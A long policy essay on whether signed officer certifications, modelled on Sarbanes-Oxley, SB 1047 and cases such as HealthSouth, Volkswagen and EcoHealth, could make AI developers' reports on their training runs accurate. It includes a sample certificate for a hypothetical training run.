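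After Enron, it was hard to know what to do with a chief executive who claimed not to have known what the accounts contained. Harvey Pitt, who headed the SEC in 2002, wanted to take that excuse away. Section 302 of the act was Congress's attempt to do so. As the U.S. Code (2010) sets it out, the chief executive and the finance chief must certify six things in every quarterly and annual report:

- They have reviewed the report.
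- Based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading.
- Based on their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects.
- They are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated them within the past 90 days, and have reported their conclusions.
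- They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls. They have also disclosed any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.
- The report says whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's figures right, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. The SEC implemented the section in 2002 through *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, which created Rule 13a-14.

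Section 404, codified in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls work, and requires the outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Emerging growth companies (a category for newer, smaller issuers) and companies below certain filing thresholds are exempt from the auditor requirement. For a training run, the equivalent would be a developer assessing whether its data filter and grader settings worked, with an outsider checking that assessment. This would help with accidents like the exposed chains of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI, where nobody lied but the controls failed.

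Section 906 adds criminal penalties. The same two officers attach a second, shorter statement that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

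The section doesn't define "wilfully". In criminal law the word usually means that people knew their conduct was unlawful. The two levels therefore differ little, because few executives would sign a report they knew to be false without suspecting that this was illegal. Both levels require knowledge, so neither punishes an executive who signs carelessly.

### How ignorance protects the signer

The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" is a knowledge qualifier, which limits a certification to what the signer knew. In section 302 it covers only the second and third items. A finance chief who never heard about a hidden loss can truthfully certify the accounts that omit it. In the fourth item, which has no qualifier, executives certify that they designed controls to bring such problems to their attention. They can't truthfully certify this if they arranged their company so that bad news never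 reached them.

The Section 906 certificate, by contrast, has no knowledge qualifier, so the officer vouches for the report outright. But a prosecutor must still prove that the officer knew the report was wrong, so omitting the qualifier makes little difference to the risk of prison.

Civil liability is broader in principle. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), which summarises a study of SEC enforcement, argues that Rule 13a-14 covers negligent certification as well as intentional lies. But from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under the rule, though it filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 and 2024 financial years alone. It usually added the false certificate to a fraud case. It has never brought a case on a negligent certificate alone, and has apparently brought only one on a knowingly false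 certificate alone. The officers it pursued mostly ran small companies, so this record gives little assurance to a reviewer dealing with a developer worth a trillion dollars.

An executive can also lose money without anyone proving what they knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, section 304 makes the chief executive and finance chief repay bonuses, share awards and profits from selling the company's shares from the 12 months after the faulty report. The section doesn't say that the misconduct must be the executive's own. Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) notes that this remedy applies only to accounting restatements, and that a false certificate can also serve as evidence that an officer is unfit, which could lead to a ban from such posts.

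A reviewer could apply the repayment idea through a contract under which the signer loses a bonus if the certificate turns out to be false. This would avoid the dispute over intent. But an executive who would lose money over an unintentional error also has a reason not to look for one, so the contract should let a signer who finds and discloses an error keep the bonus.

### Signatures further down the company

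Finance chiefs at large companies cannot personally check every figure, so many collect sub-certifications, in which lower managers sign for their own part of the work. For the example plan, the head of infrastructure could sign for the compute total, the head of data for the filter, and the head of reinforcement learning for the graders. If many groups build training environments, the head of reinforcement learning would need a signature from each group.

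The people who know the plan are often not the people who know the run, and requiring signatures helps with this. A data lead who has to sign for the biology exclusion must at least read it first. Reviewers can also see from the signature whom to interview. If one AI model wrote the code and another reviewed it, the manager should sign for a check that someone actually ran, because a signature based on the model's own summary adds very little.

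Carter Ledyard explains that section 302 binds only the chief executive and finance chief, not the staff who sign sub-certifications to support theirs. A data lead who lies to the chief executive may lose their job, and could face other charges if the lie was part of a fraud, but hasn't broken section 302. The chief executive can produce the data lead's signature as proof of having relied on it in good faith. The certification rule then covers only executives who didn't know the statement was false. A law on training runs could close this gap by penalising anyone, at any level, who knowingly signs a false statement for the reviewer.

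### California's attempt to require an oath

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's predecessor to SB 53, would have required personal signatures from executives at some AI developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March 2024 version. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, such as helping to make a weapon that causes mass casualties, and certify that determination under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't exclude such a capability would have had to adopt safeguards and certify its compliance every year, with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

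The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) put the annual certificate itself under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe any hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, give the test results, and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would be insufficient even if followed. Developers would have submitted it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

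The June text would also have required the developer to write its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. That would have made the officer's signature stronger evidence, because an officer can swear to have followed a vague protocol without committing to much.

The oath alarmed critics. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, an investor in startups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model. Brookings likewise says that a Californian court can convict someone of perjury only if they wilfully state that information is true while knowing it is false. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win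 convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove.

Wiener had the better of this argument, but section 125 of California's Penal Code would still have worried a cautious lawyer. It treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. Read literally, it could catch an officer who swears that a run was clean with no idea whether it was. An honest belief should normally be a defence, but the section helps explain why lawyers like knowledge qualifiers so much. Brookings also mentions a fear that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a company, and even a weak charge can do a lot of damage before a court throws it out.

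The critics' complaint applies much more to predictions than to a finished run. Nobody can know everything a new model might help someone do, and an officer may reasonably hesitate to swear to an estimate. But a certificate of conformity mostly covers what has already happened, such as whether the team trained on the virology papers, and an officer can find that out before signing.

Wiener removed the oath from SB 1047 in August 2024. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that the amendments replaced certifications with "statements of compliance" submitted to the Attorney General and eliminated the Frontier Model Division. False statements would fall under the existing law on false documents submitted to a public agency, which Brookings describes as civil liability. Brookings doubts that the change made much difference,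 because people seldom go to prison for perjury.

Another amendment in the same package may have weakened the statement more by limiting the bill's civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that falsely reported following its protocol might have paid no penalty under the bill itself if the run hurt nobody. The bill never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

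### What AI executives sign today

SB 53, which Wiener introduced the next year, requires neither an oath nor an officer's certificate. Its ban on materially false statements is stricter than perjury law in one respect, because the good-faith exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest. An executive who sincerely tells a reviewer that the filter worked, without asking anyone on the data team, could put the company in breach, but the company would face the penalty, not the executive.

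Executives did sign something in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies joined President Trump at the White House. The National Law Review describes the one-page result, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI committed their companies to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
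2. an internal team that determines whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who tests the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This looks a lot like section 404 with an audit committee added. The accord has no equivalent of sections 302 and 906, so no officer has to declare that a particular run followed its plan. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties, supervising agency or government certification process. It also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. An executive who signs it is making a promise about future procedures, which can't be a false statement about a finished run. The accord suggests that "it may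 make sense to codify these steps" over time, and a law that did so could also require an officer to certify that a finished run followed its plan.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes that, along with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It focuses mainly on harm to chatbot users, so it would need some adaptation to cover training runs. Industry's proposal appears more modest. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists its main duties as risk testing, published safety plans, public reports on new models, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer. The law firm's summary doesn't mention an officer's signature, but it describes an early, private draft.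 The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, so a reviewer who relies on SB 53's ban should follow the bill's progress.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also govern disclosure. Before relying on an officer's signature, a reviewer in either state would need to check whether the statute or its filing forms require one.

#### Developers on the stock exchange

Several frontier developers already come under Sarbanes-Oxley because they belong to listed companies. Google and Meta have been covered for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. It announced its first quarterly results as a public company on 4 August, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Projects $1T in SpaceX Revenue After Spending $16B on A.I* (2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, and finance chief, Bret Johnsen, must now certify its reports. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November,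 according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, will probably sign his first certificate with the annual report for 2026.

The auditor's attestation to the controls will take longer. Both companies describe themselves as non-accelerated filers on the covers of the documents that registered their shares for sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), and section 404 exempts such filers from the attestation. The exemption should be temporary for companies this large, since the category also includes companies that have been filing reports for less than a year. Anthropic's and SpaceX's auditors will probably first have to attest in the reports for 2027.

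All of these certificates concern what a company tells investors. Section 302 could apply if Anthropic's annual report falsely said that the company trains its models according to approved plans, provided the statement was material to investors. A grader that read chains of thought for a week would hardly matter to the shareholders of a company with $16.96 billion in quarterly revenue. It might matter if it led a reviewer to withdraw approval from the company's main model. Shareholders would also have little power to punish whoever signed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and that a trust elects four of the seven directors.

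A training certificate is still easier to introduce at a publicly listed developer. Such a company already needs staff who collect information from managers, test controls and prepare documents that an executive can safely sign, and the same staff could prepare the certificate for a reviewer.

### A certificate for the example run

A certificate covering the three clauses of the example plan might read as follows.

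> I am the chief technology officer of the developer. This certificate covers every stage of the Model X training run, from 3 February to 28 July, including every branch that contributed to the finished weights. I make it to the reviewer who approved the plan on 12 January.
>
> 1. The run used 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations, counting restarted attempts and graders. The head of infrastructure calculated this total from the scheduler records of the three clusters in Annex A. We used no other cluster for the run.
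> 2. Annex B lists every dataset we trained on. None of them contains a document from the virology sources in Annex C. The head of data searched the final training files for those documents on 30 July.
> 3. No grader received the model's chain of thought, except as described in Annex D. The head of reinforcement learning scanned the logged inputs of every grader on 31 July.
> 4. Annex D lists every departure from the plan that I know of. The only one is that, from 4 to 9 June, a grader for spreadsheet tasks received the chain of thought in 0.2% of its episodes.
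> 5. Before signing, I asked the three heads in writing whether they knew of any other departure. I attach their signed answers. I know of nothing that would make this certificate misleading.
>
> I declare under penalty of perjury that these statements are true.

A developer's lawyers would probably prefer a one-sentence certification that the run complied with the approved plan in all material respects. The table compares it with the longer version.

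| Statement | What would prove it false | Who would be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The run complied in all material respects | A departure that everyone agrees was material | Hardly anyone, because the signer can say it seemed minor |
| The run used 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations | Scheduler records or invoices that add up to more | The head of infrastructure, if the calculation was dishonest; the officer, if they had seen a higher total |
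| No document from Annex C was in the data | One listed paper in the training files | The head of data, if the search found it or never happened; the officer, if someone had told them |
| No grader received the chain of thought, with one exception | One more logged input that contains it | The head of reinforcement learning, if the scan found it or never happened; the officer, if someone had told them |
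| Annex D lists every departure I know of | An earlier message telling the officer about another | The officer |
| I asked the three heads in writing | No such request exists | The officer, whatever they knew about the run |

Proving a statement false does not prove that somebody lied. One log entry could disprove the third statement in the certificate, but the officer may not have known the entry existed. The fourth is harder to disprove because it concerns what the officer knew, but if a message disproves it, the officer has little defense. The fifth is the most useful to a prosecutor because officers know whether they sent three letters, and anyone can check. It is like the unqualified items in section 302, which cover what the executives did to find out.

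Suppose the developer had run the forbidden virology stage that the hypothetical engineer discovered in March. Under the one-sentence certificate, the officer could argue that a short fine-tuning stage was immaterial in a run of that size. Under the longer certificate, the second statement would be false if the training files contained a listed paper. If the head of data had signed for a search that never happened, the reviewer would know whom to pursue. If the engineer had emailed the officer in March, the officer's fourth statement would be a lie.

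The specific wording can miss a violation, because the plan excludes a whole class of material but Annex C lists only named sources. If a dangerous paper from another source got into the training data, that wouldn't make the second statement false. The fourth statement partly covers this, because it refers to any departure from the plan that the officer knows of. A broad sentence is also worth keeping for whatever the annexes miss, as long as it doesn't replace the specific ones.

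A false declaration at the end of the certificate would be perjury only if a law made it so. A private reviewer can't create that crime by adding words to a form. Without such a law, a false certificate could still support a claim for breach of contract or fraud, and in California it could put the company in breach of SB 53. If the reviewer were a federal agency, the signer could also be prosecuted, because knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime even without an oath.

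## Does swearing to compliance make the statement more accurate?

No AI company has yet had to certify its training runs in this way, so nobody can check whether a sworn account of a run is more accurate than an unsworn one. The nearest evidence comes from company financial reporting, experiments on oaths, and industries where companies vouch for technical facts that outsiders struggle to check. Certification in those industries is the most similar to certifying a training run, but the evidence from them consists of individual cases rather than controlled comparisons.

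### What investors made of the first oaths

About a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the first mass certification of American company accounts. On 27 June 2002, it told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, each with more than $1.2 billion in revenue, to swear that their recent accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they couldn't. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) reports that 688 of the companies had to respond by 14 August, and that more than 95% of those certified in time. The rest were all in bankruptcy proceedings or already had well-publicised accounting problems.

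Economists used the order to test whether the oaths told investors anything. They compared each share's return with the return that its past relationship to the market would predict:

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

Here Rᵢₜ is the return on company i's shares on day t, Rₘₜ is the market's return, and αᵢ and βᵢ are estimated from an earlier period. If investors treat the oath as good news, the abnormal return ARᵢₜ should be above zero on average.

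Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no such effect in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*. Certifying and missing the deadline were both non-events for the companies involved. Haslem's explanation, as Yeager (2007) reports in *FSU researcher*, was that the market had already sorted the good companies from the bad.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEO's/ CFO's swearing by the numbers*, studied the same order and found positive abnormal returns and a narrower gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the shares. The narrower gap suggests that dealers worried less about trading with someone better informed. Paul Griffin and David Lont, in *Taking the Oath*, concluded that certification changed how investors responded to financial reports. Hirtle notes that they found more volatile prices but no significant abnormal returns.

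An oath may matter mainly when people have doubts, which would reconcile these results. In Chang's study, the gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, used Arthur Andersen as auditor or booked revenue aggressively. Hirtle looked at 40 bank holding companies, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to judge, and estimated gains of 0.85% to 1%. The effect was significant only for banks that signed at least five days early, perhaps because the first few signatures resolved investors' doubts about the rest. An average over 688 companies, most of which nobody suspected, could easily hide such an effect. But companies filed their certificates close together, so the results may also depend on how each study corrected for whatever else moved prices that summer.

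A higher share price shows only that investors believed the sworn accounts, not that the accounts were accurate. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation clinics, had been inventing profits for years when its chief executive swore to its accounts on 14 August.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It finds that, among companies that could choose whether to certify, those that did were less likely to inflate their earnings. Companies with honest accounts may be more willing to sign, so this finding doesn't support the paper's suggestion that compulsory certification may have made the other companies more credible. By the same reasoning, a reviewer learns more from a developer that voluntarily offers a detailed certificate than from one that is required to sign.

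### Control reports that missed the weakness

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested accuracy more directly. They studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors they could link to weak internal controls. Every company in the sample had a weakness, so they could count how many had admitted it in the control reports filed with the original, misstated accounts.

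Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a weakness in their controls. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that admitted a weakness fell over time. If an AI company's reports on its own data filters and graders were equally reliable, about two out of three weaknesses that later caused trouble would have been in filters or graders the company had reported as effective.

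Some of these companies presumably didn't know about the weakness, which is easier to see after it has caused an error. Rice and Weber also warn that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never led to a restatement. But ignorance probably doesn't explain every unreported weakness, because companies that needed to raise money and companies that paid their auditors more for other services were less likely to report one. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to, perhaps because newcomers have less reason to defend controls they inherited.

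Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, 134 of which had reported weaknesses beforehand. The American Accounting Association quotes their finding that penalties were more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses than for those that had not. Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) gives their explanation that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it.

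A reviewer could easily recreate this problem. If the reviewer investigates a developer for longer when it reports a leaky data filter than when it says the filter works, the developer's officers will learn to disclose fewer problems.

### One kind of manipulation replaced another

Even if certified statements become more accurate, the conduct behind them may not improve. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004; journal version 2008) covers 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005 and measures two ways of making profits look better.

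The first uses accruals, the difference between reported profit and the cash that the business generated. Some accruals are normal, since customers often pay later. The economists estimated the normal level by comparing companies in the same industry and year:

TA/A = k₁(1/A) + k₂(ΔRev/A) + k₃(PPE/A) + ε

TA is a company's total accruals, A is its assets a year earlier, ΔRev is the change in its revenue, and PPE is the value of its property, plant and equipment. The remainder, ε, is the estimate of manipulation. It's rough because honest accounts of an unusual year can also leave a large remainder.

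The second way, which economists call real earnings management, changes the business instead of the bookkeeping. A company might cut research or advertising just before year-end to reach a profit target. In a survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of participants said they would cut such spending to meet a target, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project.

Manipulation through accruals rose from 1987, peaked during the scandals of 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after Sarbanes-Oxley. Real earnings management, such as cutting advertising to raise reported profit, fell before the law and rose after it. Companies that had only just reached an important profit target showed the same switch, probably because auditors can challenge an accrual but are unlikely to question a decision to advertise less.

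Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis and supported many of its conclusions. However, the two trends depended partly on the choice of sample and model, and companies seemed less inclined to trade one method for the other after 2002. Neither study can isolate the effect of certification, because the same act also changed auditing and the scandals themselves frightened executives.

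The substitution matters for training runs because real earnings management is often legal, and accounts that describe it can be accurate. An officer certifying that the training data included no listed virology paper could sign truthfully even if the team had trained on an AI model's summaries of those papers. A reviewer who writes a narrow certificate should expect some departures from the plan to take forms it doesn't quite cover.

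### The chief executive who signed and went free

HealthSouth's founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports that the company had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, that 15 former executives had pleaded guilty, and that all five finance chiefs who had worked under Scrushy testified against him. One of them, Bill Owens, had secretly recorded his conversations with Scrushy. The defence argued that Owens had led the fraud and hidden it from Scrushy. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Scrushy of all 36 counts.

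Scrushy's signature didn't help the prosecutors, because they still had to prove that he knew the accounts were false. As a lawyer explained in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, if the jury had believed he knew of the fraud, it would naturally have convicted him of false certification too. In 2009, the judge in a civil case, which required less proof, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

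The new law seems to have had more effect on his subordinates. According to CBS News, lower-level staff balked at continuing the fraud in mid-2002, as they faced the threat of stiff penalties for false accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, went to federal prosecutors in March 2003. He and Owens pleaded guilty to offences that included false certification. A penalty aimed at the top of the company may have frightened the people just below it, who knew what they had done and couldn't shift the blame to the five finance chiefs.

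Prosecutors have won convictions for false certification at trial. In Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2018), a jury convicted a chief executive on 21 counts, which included securities fraud and false statements to the SEC as well as false certification. His company had bought e-Bio, which purchased biodiesel from others and resold it as its own product to collect government incentives.

The SEC follows the same pattern in its civil cases, adding a claim about the certificate to a larger fraud case. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the agency has settled many claims that officers certified negligently, but brings a fraud claim if an officer contests the case.

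### Oaths in the laboratory

Financial studies can't separate the effect of an oath from that of the other changes that came with it. Researchers can isolate the oath's effect in an experiment by asking only some people to take it and then giving everyone the same chance to lie.

The most famous result in research on signed declarations turned out to be wrong. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included a field study of 13,488 car insurance policies, in which customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles. In 2020, Ariella Kristal and colleagues, including all five of the original researchers, did not find the effect in five related experiments, or when they repeated one of the original experiments with 1,235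 people, about 12 times as many as before. In 2021, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

So there is no good reason to expect that moving the declaration to the first page would make the certificate more accurate. But the dispute was mainly about where people sign, so it doesn't settle whether an oath can help at all.

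Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues got better results with a solemn oath in experiments published in 2019. Volunteers signed a promise to tell the truth before playing a game in which lying could earn them money. The oath cut lying by about half when the instructions plainly called a false message a lie, but had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral. People under oath also took longer to decide whether to lie, which suggests that they thought harder.

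A later study by Jacquemet's group, using tax declarations, is less encouraging for a reviewer. The oath reduced the number of people who lied a little, and those who changed became completely honest, but it didn't reduce the number of determined liars.

The largest test is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), led by Janis Zickfeld. It compared 21 oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer, so a reviewer drafting an oath can't rely on instinct.

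The people in these games lied for small sums, such as a bonus of a few pounds. A developer might lose a product launch worth billions of dollars if its officer admitted a departure from the plan, and nobody knows whether the effect would hold at those stakes. The participants also promised honesty in a game they would soon finish, whereas an officer who signs every quarter may stop noticing the words.

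Participants in the oath experiments also knew the truth and lied alone. An officer reports what hundreds of other people did, and may be sincere but wrong. If the report contains a lie, several people have usually contributed to it. One prepares the figure and another avoids asking about it, so each can feel fairly honest. In a 2015 study, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi paid pairs of participants when both reported the same die roll. Honest reports would match in about 17% of rounds, but the pairs reported matches in about 82%. The oath experiments didn't test whether one person's signature would restrain a group like that.

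### Contractors who scored their own security

American defence contractors provide a closer comparison. Those that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in. Since late 2020, most have had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and report the result to the Department of Defense. As with a training run, the facts are technical, the records belong to the company, and a bad answer can lose the company the contract.

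The department already had reason to doubt contractors' assurances. In 2019, its inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they didn't consistently apply the protections their contracts required. Since then, the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors that allegedly misrepresented their security. The table lists six settlements, which are not court findings that the allegations were true.

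| Contractor | Year and amount | Alleged problem | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022, $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance | Lawsuit by a former cybersecurity manager |
| Penn State University | 2024, $1.25 million | Missing controls, and misleading dates for fixing them | Lawsuit by a laboratory's former chief information officer |
| MORSECORP | 2025, $4.6 million | Didn't correct a false score | Lawsuit by an insider |
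| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025, $8.4 million | Used a system that lacked required controls | Lawsuit by a former engineering director |
| Aero Turbine and its investor | 2025, $1.75 million | Missing controls | The companies' own disclosure |
| Georgia Tech's research arm | 2025, $875,000 | Reported a score for a system that didn't exist | Lawsuit by members of its cybersecurity team |

Insiders started five of the six cases, probably in part because the act rewards them for suing. As in the fraud studies, that share isn't a detection rate, because the list includes only problems that were discovered.

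The MORSECORP case shows how far a self-assessment can be from the truth. In January 2021, the company gave itself 104 out of 110. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. According to the settlement, the company didn't correct its score with the government until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The first score may have come from an honest misreading of the requirements, but the company left it in place for 11 months after learning of the lower one.

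The government responded by bringing in accredited outside assessors. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme increasingly requires them for contractors with more sensitive information, and the department's schedule extended this requirement to many more contracts from November 2026. A senior company official must still affirm compliance every year. The department evidently still values the signature, but no longer wants to rely on it alone for the most sensitive information.

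### Facebook's chief executive certifies privacy

In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The new order required Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complied, and every year that the company complied with the order as a whole. A false certificate could bring civil and criminal penalties. This requirement is probably the closest existing model for making the head of an AI developer certify technical controls.

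The order also addressed a failure of outside checking. Under the earlier order, the accounting firm PwC had assessed Facebook's privacy controls every two years. It found them effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. The public learned the full story in March 2018 from journalists and Christopher Wylie, who had worked for Cambridge Analytica. The 2019 order required the new assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers asserted.

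In May 2023, the FTC said that this assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and that their breadth posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and had let some app developers keep getting users' data after promising to cut them off. Facebook, by then called Meta, dismissed the FTC's action as a political stunt and fought it in court.

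Facebook's record does not prove that the certificates failed. The Messenger Kids problem arose before the new order took effect, and Facebook itself disclosed the problem with app developers in 2020. The FTC's announcement accused the company, not Zuckerberg personally, of breaking its promises. But the weaknesses in the programme became known because someone other than the signer had authority to test it. An officer can honestly certify a large programme and still miss problems that an assessor finds by sampling its records.

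### Volkswagen's certificates of conformity

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a model in the United States. The agency bases its decision largely on the carmaker's own tests and statements. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for its diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards by using software that detected official tests. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the test and much less on the road.

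In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars with emissions-measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the work and expected it to show that diesels sold in America were clean. A BMW generally met the limit for nitrogen oxides, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times.

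After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, when regulators were withholding approval for its next models. The company had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, engineers objected to the software around 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and not to get caught. Apparently no insider told the authorities for nearly nine years. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and explained the cheating to California's regulators, but by then the regulators had the road measurements and had spent months asking why the cars failed.

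The outsiders succeeded because they could measure a finished car in conditions that Volkswagen didn't control. A reviewer has no equivalent road test for the grader rule, so a false certificate about that rule could go undetected indefinitely.

### What a reviewer gains from the signature

The clearest benefit of certification is that someone can be held responsible. The Justice Department could compare MORSECORP's dated score with the consultant's, and HealthSouth's finance chiefs pleaded guilty over what they had signed. Certification probably also makes people more careful, judging by the slower decisions under oath and the nervous staff at HealthSouth. It should improve record-keeping too, because an officer who may have to defend a signature will want the search results on file, but none of these studies measures record-keeping directly.

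For the example run, these effects would help most with accidents. A head of reinforcement learning who has to sign for the graders may scan their inputs for the first time and find the spreadsheet tasks that exposed the chain of thought. If the same person had deliberately let the graders read it, the certificate would be one more false statement for the reviewer to disprove. At HealthSouth, MORSECORP and Volkswagen, an insider's report or an outsider's measurements revealed the concealed facts, rather than the signature.

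## What does pathogen research show about relying on declarations and insiders?

A laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens often has something closer to an approved plan than Volkswagen or the defence contractors, which had to meet rules written for a whole industry. An agency reads a description of particular experiments and accepts it on certain conditions. The agency then relies largely on the laboratory to report whether the work met those conditions.

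### A growth limit for engineered viruses

In May 2014, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), awarded the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance a five-year grant to study how bat coronaviruses might come to infect people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did some of the laboratory work, which included building chimeras (viruses that combine parts of different natural viruses).

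That October, the White House paused federal funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which set out HHS's case against EcoHealth, NIAID asked in 2016 whether the pause applied to the grant. EcoHealth replied that its chimeras were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and tell NIAID if one grew unexpectedly well. NIAID agreed that the pause didn't apply and wrote a version of this offer into the grant.

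The limit was growth of one log, or ten times that of the comparison virus. The condition changed from one grant notice to the next, which made even this numerical limit harder to check.

| Notice | Limit | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than one log above the parent virus | Stop all experiments with the virus and send NIAID the data |
| 2017 | None, because NIH left the condition out by mistake | Nothing stated in the notice |
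| 2018 | More than one log above wild strains | Notify NIAID immediately; further work might need a review |

The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that nobody had defined "immediately."

In the 2018–19 grant year, the Wuhan researchers infected mice that carried the human receptor for these viruses. Mice given one chimera became sicker than those given its parent virus. PolitiFact puts the chimera's viral load at 1,000 to 10,000 times the parent's (three to four logs). In a letter to Congress, NIH (2021) called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had failed to report it right away. NIH also said the viruses in the study were genetically far too distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

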